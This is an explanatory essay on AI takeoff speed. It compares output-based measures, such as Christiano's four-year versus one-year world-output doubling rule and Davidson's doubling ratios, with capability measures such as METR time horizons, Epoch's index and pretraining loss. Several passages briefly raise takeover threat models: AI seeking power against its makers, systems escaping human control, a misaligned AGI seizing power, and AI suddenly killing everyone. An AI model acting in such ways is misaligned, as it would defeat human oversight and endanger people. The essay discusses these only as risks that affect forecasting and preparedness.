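# Measuring AI Takeoff by Economic Output and by Capability: Why the Two Disagree

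## What takeoff is and why its speed matters

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from having modest effects on the world to transforming it. Takeoff speed describes how long that period lasts. It differs from AI timelines, which concern when advanced AI arrives. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French centre for AI safety, distinguishes the two, since someone can expect advanced AI to arrive late and takeoff to last weeks, or expect it to arrive soon and takeoff to last ten years.

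The usual reason for expecting a takeoff is a feedback loop. The essay *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, from the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains it with a coding assistant that does 1% of the work of creating a new AI system. A better assistant might do 5% of that work, and a later one 50%. A system that could do anything people do could do all of the work, running as millions of copies and working faster than any human staff. Each generation of AI would then shorten the wait for the next. Forecasters disagree widely about how strong this loop is and how soon it would matter outside the companies that build AI.

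### Bostrom's three speeds

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its best-known early definition in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom's takeoff runs from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, meaning a machine that far surpasses people in nearly every intellectual domain. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, sets out the small model behind these categories:

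Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making a system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected the effort to grow once a machine reached human level, at first because success would attract money and people, and later because the machine would work on improving itself. Past a point Bostrom calls crossover, the system's own work drives most of its further improvement. If recalcitrance holds steady or falls, the system then improves very quickly. Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though a slow one remained possible.

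The guide's author doubted the argument and used an example to show how weak such feedback can be. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. The company saves 0.05% of its time, so its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback loop is too weak to count as an explosion. A project must produce a large share of its own inputs for the loop to have much effect.

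The definition was hard to use because "human level" does not identify a specific moment. Computers already beat every person at some tasks, as the researcher Tom Davidson notes in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, because they can draw on enormous amounts of data, think fast and memorise reliably. They may lag for a long time at tasks where those advantages matter less, so two observers could watch the same systems for years and disagree about whether takeoff had started. The research group AI Impacts similarly called the criteria for a takeoff having occurred "generally ambiguous" in *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020). It turned instead to a rule that anyone with output statistics can check, at least afterwards. Under this rule, which comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, takeoff is slow if world output doubles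 over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

Davidson had another reason to move away from Bostrom's version, which covers only the period after AI matches people. According to the summary of Davidson's research published in 2023 by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Davidson thinks there is more disagreement about the speed of the earlier period, from AI that is below human level but already hugely influential to AI that matches people.

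The change of definition also changed what "slow" means. A takeoff that is slow by Christiano's rule might last only a few years, which Bostrom would have called moderate. Readers who take "slow takeoff" to mean gradual change over generations will therefore misunderstand the term.

Later writers also needed a more exact endpoint than "human level", and many use artificial general intelligence (AGI). Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) defines AGI as an AI system, or a collection of systems, that can do virtually all the cognitive tasks a human can do. These tasks go beyond office work to include anything a person could in principle do remotely and anything the brain does on the spot. A plumber's cognitive tasks include looking at and listening to the leak, choosing a plan, and deciding from second to second what the hands should do. Turning the wrench is a physical task, so a world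 with AGI could still have a shortage of plumbers.

### Output, growth and doubling time

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the money value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period. A final good or service is one bought by its last user. In an example from *Measuring GDP*, an explainer from the International Monetary Fund, bread is the final product and flour is an intermediate input, so statisticians count only the bread to avoid counting the flour twice. GDP includes some things that nobody sells in a market, such as defence and state education, but it leaves out unpaid work. If a baker bakes a loaf for his family instead of selling it, only the ingredients he bought count towards GDP.

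That loaf roughly illustrates what happens when an AI company builds a powerful system and keeps it for its own use. What the company buys to build the system shows up in the accounts, but most of the value of what the system can do doesn't until the company sells something.

Prices rise from year to year, so comparing output across time requires real GDP, which statisticians calculate by adjusting GDP for inflation with a price index called a deflator. Real growth is the yearly percentage change in real GDP. Gross world product, or GWP, is the same quantity for the whole world. The IMF calculates world growth as an average of countries' growth rates, weighted by purchasing power, meaning what a currency buys at home, instead of by market exchange rates. The world growth figure depends partly on this choice. For most emerging and developing economies, the market exchange rate against the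 dollar is two to four times the purchasing-power rate, so they count for far more in the IMF's average than they would at market rates.

Doubling time is the number of years output takes to double at a given growth rate. With a yearly growth rate g, written as a decimal, it is

Doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. According to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), the world economy grew by 3.5% in 2025, and in October 2026 the IMF expected 3.1% for the year. At the first of these rates output doubles in about 20 years, and at the second in nearly 23.

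The same forecast shows why AI's effect is hard to see in a single figure for the world economy. The IMF reported that the AI boom was offsetting damage from sharply higher oil and gas prices. Headline growth fell from one year to the next, but it would presumably have fallen further without the boom. World output reflects everything that helps or hurts the economy, so finding AI's contribution requires estimating what would have happened without it.

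### Capabilities takeoff and impact takeoff

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes capabilities takeoff from impact takeoff. Capabilities takeoff is how quickly AI systems improve as they collectively approach and surpass human intelligence, and impact takeoff is how quickly AI's effect on the world grows from significant to transformative. The two can happen at different speeds, as they have with earlier technologies. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson gives the example of computers and the internet, which took decades to noticeably affect GDP growth.

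Each question needs different evidence. An output measure tracks the economy, for instance by how long gross world product (GWP) takes to double. A capability measure tracks what AI systems can do, whether or not anyone has deployed them, using tests or estimates of the work they could take over. Davidson thought AI's impact was probably more important than its capabilities, though harder to forecast because more things influence it. The *Takeoff speeds report* nonetheless mainly emphasizes capabilities, partly because economic metrics are lagging indicators and may not show a change until long after dangerous capabilities exist.

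The gap between the two kinds of measure is easiest to see inside the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. A company can use such a model for its own software and research before releasing it to customers, or without ever releasing it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that developed it, and add that the system is by then functioning and generating value. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object that "exclusively" is too narrow, since a company may use a model for sensitive work such as AI research or generating training data while also selling access to it. Their definition suits an inspector looking for risks, but an unreleased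 model shows the gap between capability and output more clearly, because it has no customers whose spending could appear in economic statistics. It also has no outside users, independent researchers or journalists to try it and report what it can do.

### Why the speed matters

Bostrom sorted takeoffs by speed because speed affects which responses are feasible. A government can hold hearings, write a law and train inspectors during a ten-year takeoff, but during one that lasts a weekend it can use only the arrangements already in place. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* gives more specific reasons why speed matters.

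Takeoff speed affects the chance of a warning shot, an event that gives clear evidence of danger while people can still act on it. Davidson's example is AI that is unmistakably seeking power against its makers' wishes. The warning has to come before the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. In a faster takeoff, people have less time to respond to a warning, and fewer of them are paying attention when it comes. Davidson separately asks when there will be clear evidence that AI is going to transform the world. Accelerating GDP would be good evidence of that, but very weak evidence of whether the systems behind it were trying to escape human control. Somebody would have to examine the systems to find that out.

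Speed also affects how much useful alignment research can happen before dangerous AI systems exist. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and a misaligned system is one that pursues other goals. Before anyone builds a system that could threaten humanity's survival, developers may well build weaker ones with a similar structure and similar behaviour. Davidson expects alignment research on those weaker systems to be especially valuable, since its results are more likely to carry over. A fast takeoff shortens the period in which researchers can study the weaker systems before the dangerous ones arrive. If the most relevant models are in internal deployment, the developer's own staff can study them but most other researchers can't, so outside researchers get even less time.

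Takeoff speed also affects the distribution of power. New methods take time to spread between companies and countries. Rivals can catch up in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one the leader may have a vastly stronger system before anyone else has a comparable one. Davidson uses Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" for the extreme case, a lead large enough to make complete domination of the world possible. A slow takeoff makes that less likely because more parties have advanced AI. It isn't necessarily safe, though, since each additional developer might be careless.

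Weaker systems can also change the strategic situation before AGI arrives, and the slower the takeoff, the more they will have changed it. Davidson mentions geopolitics and the balance between attack and defence in computer security. Plans that depend on today's institutions and alliances may be out of date by the time anyone needs them, so Davidson suggests that a slow takeoff might favour building general influence over making specific plans.

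Hardening means strengthening defences, for instance by repairing software flaws, before attackers or misaligned systems can exploit a new capability. Its success depends on hardening time, the calendar time between a usable warning and the arrival of the threat. A defender who learns in March of a capability that attackers will have in September has six months. The time the world economy takes to double doesn't change that, unless the doubling itself provides the warning.

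Davidson also lists a consideration that makes a slow takeoff look less beneficial. If the amount of computing and research needed to build AGI is held fixed, a slower takeoff brings AGI sooner than a faster one would, because useful AI arrives earlier and speeds up the research. The extra years of a slow takeoff can therefore come from an earlier start rather than a later arrival of AGI, and they help only people who notice that the takeoff has begun.

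Anyone who relies on economic statistics may notice takeoff late. In the hopeful case, world output first doubles over four years, everyone sees that something extraordinary is under way, and governments and companies have years to respond before the most powerful systems exist. This requires growth to pick up early enough relative to the capabilities that create the danger, so a slow doubling doesn't guarantee time to prepare.

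## Measuring takeoff by doublings of world output

Paul Christiano proposed the rule in *Takeoff Speeds*, a February 2018 blog post. Takeoff is slow if world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling, and fast if it doesn't. Christiano also expected an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling.

The four-year doubling must end before the one-year doubling begins, which is why the word "complete" matters. Suppose output grows by 3% a year for three years and then doubles in the fourth. Over the four years it grows by a factor of 1.03³ × 2, or about 2.19, but nearly all of that growth comes in the last year. If overlapping intervals were allowed, any one-year doubling would also create a four-year doubling, unless the economy had been shrinking beforehand, and almost no takeoff would count as fast.

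Because growth compounds, doubling output in four years takes about 19% a year and not 25%. The doubling-time formula gives these values:

| Average growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 3% | about 23 years |
| 9% | 8 years |
| 19% | 4 years |
| 41% | 2 years |
| 100% | 1 year |

Even the "slow" threshold is far outside recent experience. In the series Davidson uses in the *Takeoff speeds report*, the five-year average of world growth last exceeded 5% in 1974. But growth need not be even to meet the threshold. Four years at 5%, 10%, 25% and 40% also double output, and the first year would look like an ordinary boom.

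### Why Christiano chose output

Christiano expects extremely powerful AI to have many effects, and faster growth is one of the simpler ones to measure. In a 2018 post, quoted by a reader in the discussion of the forum post *Heretical thoughts on AI*, Christiano calls output "a good barometer for other transformative effects, including large military advantages". Davidson likewise uses GDP because it correlates with military power, technological progress and civilisation's total productive capacity. Davidson also expects growth to stay steady or slow without advanced AI or a breakthrough of similar size, such as radical biotechnology. If growth accelerated with no other apparent cause, it would be reasonable to attribute most of the acceleration to AI.

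Christiano's main claim is that before anybody builds the most powerful AI, which might raise growth to 100% a year, somebody will build weaker AI that might raise it to 50%. Christiano thought the gap between those two stages would probably last years rather than months or decades. Even two years of 50% growth would multiply output by 2.25, enough to complete the four-year doubling. The most powerful systems would then arrive in a world that AI had already changed drastically, where most people were already alarmed.

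In the fast scenario that Christiano was arguing against, growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%, and whoever builds the first AGI gains a decisive strategic advantage. In that scenario, but not in Christiano's, planners can assume that today's economy and military balance will last until shortly before AGI arrives. This is why Christiano described a slow takeoff as one in which AI has a larger impact sooner. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a record of a debate between the two, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects to come later, counting from today. The effects come "sooner" only relative to the arrival of superintelligence. The objection is fair, but it doesn't affect the rule, which compares one doubling with another regardless of when either happens.

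When Christiano wrote the post, he put the probability of a fast takeoff at about 30%. In a later reply to the forum post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, he raised it to between 40% and 50%. Almost all of that probability was on scenarios close to the boundary between slow and fast, where, for example, output nearly doubles in the four years before the one-year doubling. He gave less than 10% to AI jumping abruptly past everything before it, so the higher figure doesn't mean he had adopted the view he argued against in 2018.

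Other forecasters are also divided. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance that world output would double within a four-year interval before 2050 at 43% (WilliamKiely, 2020, *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*). On related questions, they gave a 57% chance that a four-year doubling would come before the first one-year doubling, and a 61% chance that an eight-year doubling would come before a two-year one.

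### Doubling ratios and the historical record

Davidson turns Christiano's yes-or-no rule into a scale by dividing each doubling time by the next. If output takes 24 years to double, then 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls a ratio of 4 or more fast and a ratio of 2 or less slow, so ratios between 2 and 4 are intermediate. Christiano's best guess in 2017 was ratios of about 2. Davidson expected a couple of ratios of 3 or 4 and then ratios slightly below 2, but gave more than a 20% chance to a ratio above 8.

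These differences matter a great deal in calendar time. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, a doubling that takes 23 years is followed by four that take 11.5, 5.8, 2.9 and 1.4 years, so nearly 22 years pass before the start of the first doubling that takes less than a year. If each takes a quarter as long, only two doublings come first, taking 5.8 and 1.4 years, and the wait is about seven years.

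The same path can also be fast on the scale and slow under the rule. Davidson's sequence of doubling times, 24, 8, 2 and 1 years, is fast on the scale because it contains a ratio of 4, from 8 to 2. It is slow under Christiano's rule because output at least doubles over the four years ending with the two-year doubling, before the one-year doubling starts.

To see what ratios are normal, Davidson calculated them from a data set on gross world product compiled by the researcher David Roodman. The more recent part of the results is as follows:

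| Period ending | Ratio of the previous doubling time to this one | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 0.5 | 1,055 |
| 1500 | 2.0 | 539 |
| 1820 | 2.4 | 223 |
| 1870 | 2.7 | 83 |
| 1913 | 2.5 | 33 |
| 1940 | 1.1 | 31 |
| 1962 | 1.2 | 26 |
| 1977 | 1.7 | 15 |
| 2000 | 0.7 | 23 |
| 2019 | 1.2 | 19 |

The four ratios from 1500 to 1913 lie between 2 and 3, and every ratio since then is below 2. The ratio for 2000 is 0.7, which means that growth had slowed. Industrialisation transformed the world economy but never produced a ratio of 3, so by this standard it was a fairly gradual takeoff. A ratio of 4 would mark a more abrupt acceleration than any in the last nine centuries.

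AI Impacts looked further back for exceptions to Christiano's pattern. Using estimates of gross world product from Wikipedia, it checked whether each doubling followed a completed doubling that took at most four times as long. It found two apparent exceptions. Output doubled in the thousand years from 4000 BC to 3000 BC, but had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. It also doubled in the 6,000 years from 10,000 BC to 4000 BC, and there is no record of an earlier doubling that took 24,000 years or less.

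The second case overlaps with the beginning of agriculture, around 9000 BC, but the data are sparse. At the rate of growth just before it, output would have taken about 45,000 years to double, so AI Impacts thought it unlikely that output had doubled earlier within 24,000 years. The period after 1300 nearly qualified as another case. Output doubled in 300 years and hadn't doubled in the preceding 1,200, but it had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200. Output had fallen between 1100 and 1300, so part of the later growth was recovery.

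A fast takeoff would therefore have few precedents, all from the periods with the weakest estimates. This is some reason to expect a slow takeoff, but the evidence is limited because the search covers only a handful of large accelerations, and none of them came from a technology that could do its own research.

Davidson's other output measure is the time growth takes to rise from 5% a year to 20%. A rate of 5%, well above the recent 3%, would be a sign of something unusual, provided the growth came mainly from new technology and not from recovery after a war or disaster. At 20%, Davidson expects people to struggle to keep up. The measure is easier to understand than a ratio, though its endpoints are more arbitrary. It also covers an earlier part of takeoff than Christiano's rule does. An economy growing at 20% a year doubles in just under four years, so Davidson's measure ends at about the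 rate that a four-year doubling requires, while Christiano's rule concerns the step from there to 100%. If growth took ten years to rise from 5% to 20% and then jumped to 100% within months, takeoff would be slow by Davidson's measure but could still be fast by Christiano's rule.

### Where the rule gives odd answers

*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* raises the possibility that steady technical progress produces a sudden jump in output. The post divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. The AI part can grow for years while too small to affect the total much, and by the time it is large enough to matter, it may be about to overtake the rest.

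Christiano answered with a simple model in which AI substitutes perfectly for people, so total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the total first doubles within a year when AI output grows from 100% to 300% of human output. The table shows this case and one in which AI output quadruples every year, with human output fixed at 100.

| Time | Total output if AI output triples yearly | Total output if AI output quadruples yearly |
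|---|---|---|
| 4 years before the one-year doubling | 101 | 100 |
| 3 years before | 104 | 101 |
| 2 years before | 111 | 103 |
| 1 year before | 133 | 113 |
| Start of the one-year doubling | 200 | 150 |
| End of the one-year doubling | 400 | 300 |

If AI output triples each year, world output almost doubles in the four years before its first one-year doubling. Ordinary growth in human output makes up the small shortfall, so the takeoff is slow. If AI output quadruples each year, world output rises by only half in those four years, too little for ordinary growth to make up the difference, and the takeoff is fast. The threshold in this model is AI output growing about threefold a year.

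The tripling case also partly supports the original post. Two years before the one-year doubling starts, AI has added only about 11% to what people produce. Most of the "four-year" doubling happens in the last two years, so an observer relying on output would have much less than four years of clear warning. The time statisticians need to publish and revise the figures would shorten that warning further.

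Christiano thought at the time that AI output was growing more than threefold a year, which on this model alone would point to a fast takeoff. He expected several things to slow it down. People and AI systems may produce more together than they would separately, which brings some of the growth forward. AI progress also depends on computers and large experiments, so doubling the supply of researchers wouldn't double the research. Investment can't keep growing at its recent pace once it is very large. On the other hand, most AI systems might work on AI research even if few people do. If half of all AI labour went into improving AI, progress could begin to accelerate when that labour matched millions of people instead of billions.

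The last possibility creates a measurement problem, because measuring output then requires deciding what AI research is worth compared with other work. Christiano thought it fairly likely that takeoff would be fast by some reasonable ways of valuing output and slow by others. He thought the biggest question was how much revenue AI would earn before it became transformative. Tens of trillions of dollars would very likely mean a slow takeoff, but if AI earned only tens or hundreds of billions, the answer would depend heavily on how to value speculative investment in AGI.

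Regulation can separate output from capability more completely. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"*, another forum post, considers a world in which governments keep AI from changing sectors such as housing and medicine. Very strong AI tools might then exist for years without making everyone rich. They might still help with AI safety research, which, according to the post, the same political forces were unlikely to block. Capabilities would have risen gradually, with time to study them, but under Christiano's rule the takeoff wouldn't count as slow unless output doubled.

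A commenter on *Heretical thoughts on AI* doubts that regulation could hold back growth on that scale. Restrictions matter when an economy grows by 2% or 3%, the commenter argues, but if AI made 20% or 30% possible, some countries would adopt it and the rest would follow once they saw they were falling behind. This is plausible if the countries have time. The slower countries must see the early adopters' gains and then change their laws, and during those years developers may produce much stronger AI.

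Davidson describes how AI's impact could be either more or less sudden than the growth in its capabilities. If regulation blocks nearly all economic use of AI until a misaligned AGI seizes power, the impact is much more sudden. Alternatively, capabilities could improve very quickly while the barriers to using them fall over several decades. Output would then accelerate gradually, and the takeoff could count as slow despite the rapid improvement in capabilities.

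The rule is least informative if a catastrophe comes before either doubling. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky mainly expects growth to stay near 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. This scenario has no four-year doubling, so the takeoff isn't slow. It has no one-year doubling either, unless an AI consuming the solar system within days counts as growth in world output, and Yudkowsky was willing to call the scenario fast on that condition. Otherwise, the rule doesn't distinguish this scenario from one in which AI disappoints and growth stays at 3% forever, because neither contains a four-year or one-year doubling.

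Such cases help explain why some researchers want to drop the vocabulary of takeoff speed. *Thomas Larsen's Shortform* lists takeoff speed among the concepts that AI safety debates rely on too much, partly because "fast" and "slow" have several competing definitions, including Christiano's.

### What short timelines imply

Under this rule, anyone who expects both transformative AI soon and a slow takeoff must also expect growth to speed up soon. If the first one-year doubling starts at the beginning of 2031, the takeoff counts as slow only if world output has doubled over a four-year period ending by the end of 2030. The latest such period starts in January 2027, and output would have to grow by an average of about 19% a year over those four years.

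Official forecasts are far below that. According to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) expected in December 2026 that the world economy would grow by 3.2% that year and by 3.3% in both 2027 and 2028. If the OECD is right about 2027 and 2028, output would have to grow by about 37% in both 2029 and 2030 to complete the doubling. If it grew by 3.3% again in 2029, it would have to grow by 81% in 2030.

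The OECD thought AI could do more for growth than its forecast assumes, adding 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth if firms used it more widely and intensively. Even if output growth rose by the full 0.6 points, the world economy would grow by 3.9% a year and take about 18 years to double. The estimate is for something like current AI, so it doesn't rule out much faster growth from later systems. But those systems would have to arrive and spread through the economy very soon to complete a doubling by the end of 2030.

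Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the AI Impacts search for precedents, concludes that short timelines imply a fast takeoff by this definition. He expects output to double within a year or less once superintelligence exists. A slow takeoff would therefore require weaker systems to spread widely enough, and for long enough, to double the economy beforehand. If superintelligence is only a few years away, they won't have time to do this. Even if AI capability improved smoothly every month until 2031, the takeoff would still be fast, because the economy would have had too little time to respond.

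Kokotajlo's conclusion depends on superintelligence producing a one-year doubling almost at once. Suppose developers create it at the end of 2030, but the time needed to build factories and power stations limits growth to 10% in 2031, 20% in 2032, 30% in 2033 and 40% in 2034. Output would more than double over those four years, and if the first one-year doubling started in 2035, the takeoff would count as slow. But superintelligence would have existed before growth accelerated, so the four-year doubling would give no warning of its arrival.

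## Measuring takeoff by what AI systems can do

Davidson's main capability measure is the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them. Each task counts in proportion to what people earn for doing it. If bookkeeping made up 3% of all pay for cognitive work and legal drafting 1%, AI that could take over bookkeeping would raise the automatable share three times as much as AI that could take over legal drafting, even if legal drafting were harder to automate.

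AI can "readily" automate a task if doing so would be profitable and an organisation could make the change with less than a year of adjustment, such as building software and rearranging work around it. This excludes AI that drafts contracts well but costs more than the lawyer, and AI that a hospital could use only after spending three years rebuilding its records. The change doesn't need to have happened yet, so a system deployed internally counts as much as one on sale. The measure still depends partly on economics, because cheaper computing can raise the share without any model becoming smarter.

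In 2023 Davidson forecast that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, weighted by pay, to being able to do all of them. Nobody can check the forecast yet, because nobody can say with confidence whether AI has passed 20%, or when. Davidson calls the measure mostly unmeasurable. Finding the share would require a list of these tasks, the pay for each, and a test of how well AI does each one after up to a year of adaptation. For most tasks, nobody has tried the adaptation. A firm that successfully adapts AI to a task will usually start using it, so the best evidence comes from deployment, which a capability measure is supposed to avoid waiting for.

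Researchers therefore track measures of the models themselves, most prominently the length of the tasks a model can complete, its combined score on many tests, and how well it predicts text.

### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, expresses capability in human working time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long humans take to complete the software tasks that the model solves with 50% probability. METR times people on tasks of different lengths and has each model attempt the same tasks. Models generally succeed less often on longer tasks. METR fits a curve to the results, with human time on a logarithmic scale, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

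AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the METR researchers behind the method, gives the example of Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. METR could give only a minimum for Anthropic's later Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports this as "at least" 16 hours, which METR described as near the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. The 16 hours refer to how long the tasks would take a person, although Anthropic writes that the model could "work for" that long. The model may finish much sooner, and it fails half the time on tasks at its horizon.

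The trend in time horizons matters more for takeoff than any single reading. METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post about METR's revised estimates, reports that the doubling time fell to about three and a half months on newer models, or roughly tenfold growth a year. The step from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview is at least 1.7 doublings, which is about a year of progress at the older rate and six months at the newer one.

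The trend's reliability depends partly on whether each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models, while elsewhere the relationship was close to linear. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model generation that crosses the flat range will appear to improve unusually fast, so some of the acceleration in the chart could come from using human time as the scale.

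The human times are uncertain too. METR averages the times of the successful attempts at each task, which ignores the people who failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't change the doubling time. But the doubling time could still be biased if METR's stronger workers did the harder tasks, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they are for an ordinary worker. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

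So the pace of growth is better established than the horizons themselves, at least within the range that the tasks cover. Above that range the measure stops working, because once models pass nearly every task, a slightly better model and a much better one get similar results. An acceleration could then go unnoticed. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update for the last quarter of the year, that the capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

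### Composite indices

Individual benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems, have the same ceiling problem. Every good model in 2026 may pass a test that every model failed in 2023, so the test distinguishes between models only for the short time in between. A composite index combines many such tests into one longer scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines 37 benchmarks, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*.

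The statistics come from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the model for a mathematics index that Epoch built to be comparable with the ECI:

Probability that model i answers question j correctly = σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. σ turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of success. With a set to 1, the chance rises to 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty and 88% when it is two units above. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results together, so a model can have a score even if it never took some of the tests.

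The units are arbitrary. Epoch scaled the mathematics index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. A score of 150 doesn't mean 15% more ability than 130, just as 30 degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as 15. Rates of change are still useful if a point represents about the same difference in ability anywhere on the scale, which is an assumption of the model.

Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering, in that month. Ivanov's post *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (30 November 2026) cites a more recent Epoch figure of 16.6 points a year.

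In April 2026, Epoch tested whether progress had accelerated by fitting eight kinds of curve to four capability measures. It fitted each curve to the earlier data and checked how well the curve predicted the later data, which guards against choosing a curve only because it matches past data closely. For the ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index, two straight lines described the data best, one for non-reasoning models and one for reasoning models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

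The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML is a set of machine-learning problems on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data, so it might have missed a change. But the result fits a worry about the other three measures, which concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer automatically. Developers have trained models hard on such problems, and progress on work that is difficult to check may not have accelerated as much. The three measures' focus on easily checked work leaves a serious gap for Davidson's measure, which covers every kind of cognitive task.

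Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI from internal as well as public benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's. According to Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic's scores followed a straight line until Mythos Preview. The post estimates from a chart that Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 in February 2026 and Mythos Preview about 161 two months later, a gain that previously took around six months.

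The estimated acceleration depends on where the analyst has the trend line change slope. If the change is at Opus 4.5, Anthropic's slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it is one model later, at Opus 4.6, the slope rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. The larger figure mostly reflects the single jump to Mythos Preview. Such a jump doesn't establish a faster trend, because a company that trains an unusually large model gets a one-time gain, after which progress may continue at the old rate.

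METR later charted the Anthropic index with some unnamed models included. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew that chart in several ways and concluded that a jump alone doesn't fit the points, but a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits quite well. That would be an acceleration, though far smaller than 4.28 times. METR couldn't publish most of the underlying data, so outsiders can't check much more than the shape of the points.

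### Pretraining loss

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. Later stages, called post-training, turn the base model into an assistant. They include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results.

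Pretraining loss measures only the first stage. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". After doing this for every token in a text, the tester takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages them:

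Loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.25. The negative logarithms are 0.105, 0.693 and 1.386, and the loss is their average, 0.728. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero.

The loss is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.693 gives a perplexity of 2, meaning the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

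One advantage of loss over a benchmark is that it can keep registering improvement after models have passed every question in a test. Another is its well-studied relationship with the resources that go into a model. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes how loss falls as a power law in model size, data and computation. Under a simple power law, each doubling of computation multiplies the loss by the same factor, slightly below one. If computation doubles every year, the loss therefore falls by a slightly smaller amount each year. If a developer sees it falling faster than this, they must have increased resources more quickly, found better methods, or changed the measurement.

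Companies rarely publish these figures, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did so in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he called progress in training better compressors key to understanding advances in AI (Pachocki, 2026). A good predictor can act as a compressor because it can store a text in less space, recording only where its predictions were off.

The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, from 2022, all tested on the same text from OpenAI's own codebase. OpenAI had kept that text out of their training, so the models couldn't have memorised it. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's analysis, fitted two straight lines to the data:

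| Period | Fall in loss per year | Approximate rise in the typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to early 2026 | 0.022 | 2% a year |
| From February 2026 | 0.156 | 17% a year |

The second line is 7.1 times as steep as the first. At these rates, six months of progress after the break equals about three and a half years of progress before it. The fit leaves out an internal OpenAI model that also appears on the chart. Other ways of fitting the trend give an acceleration of roughly four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on METR's work.

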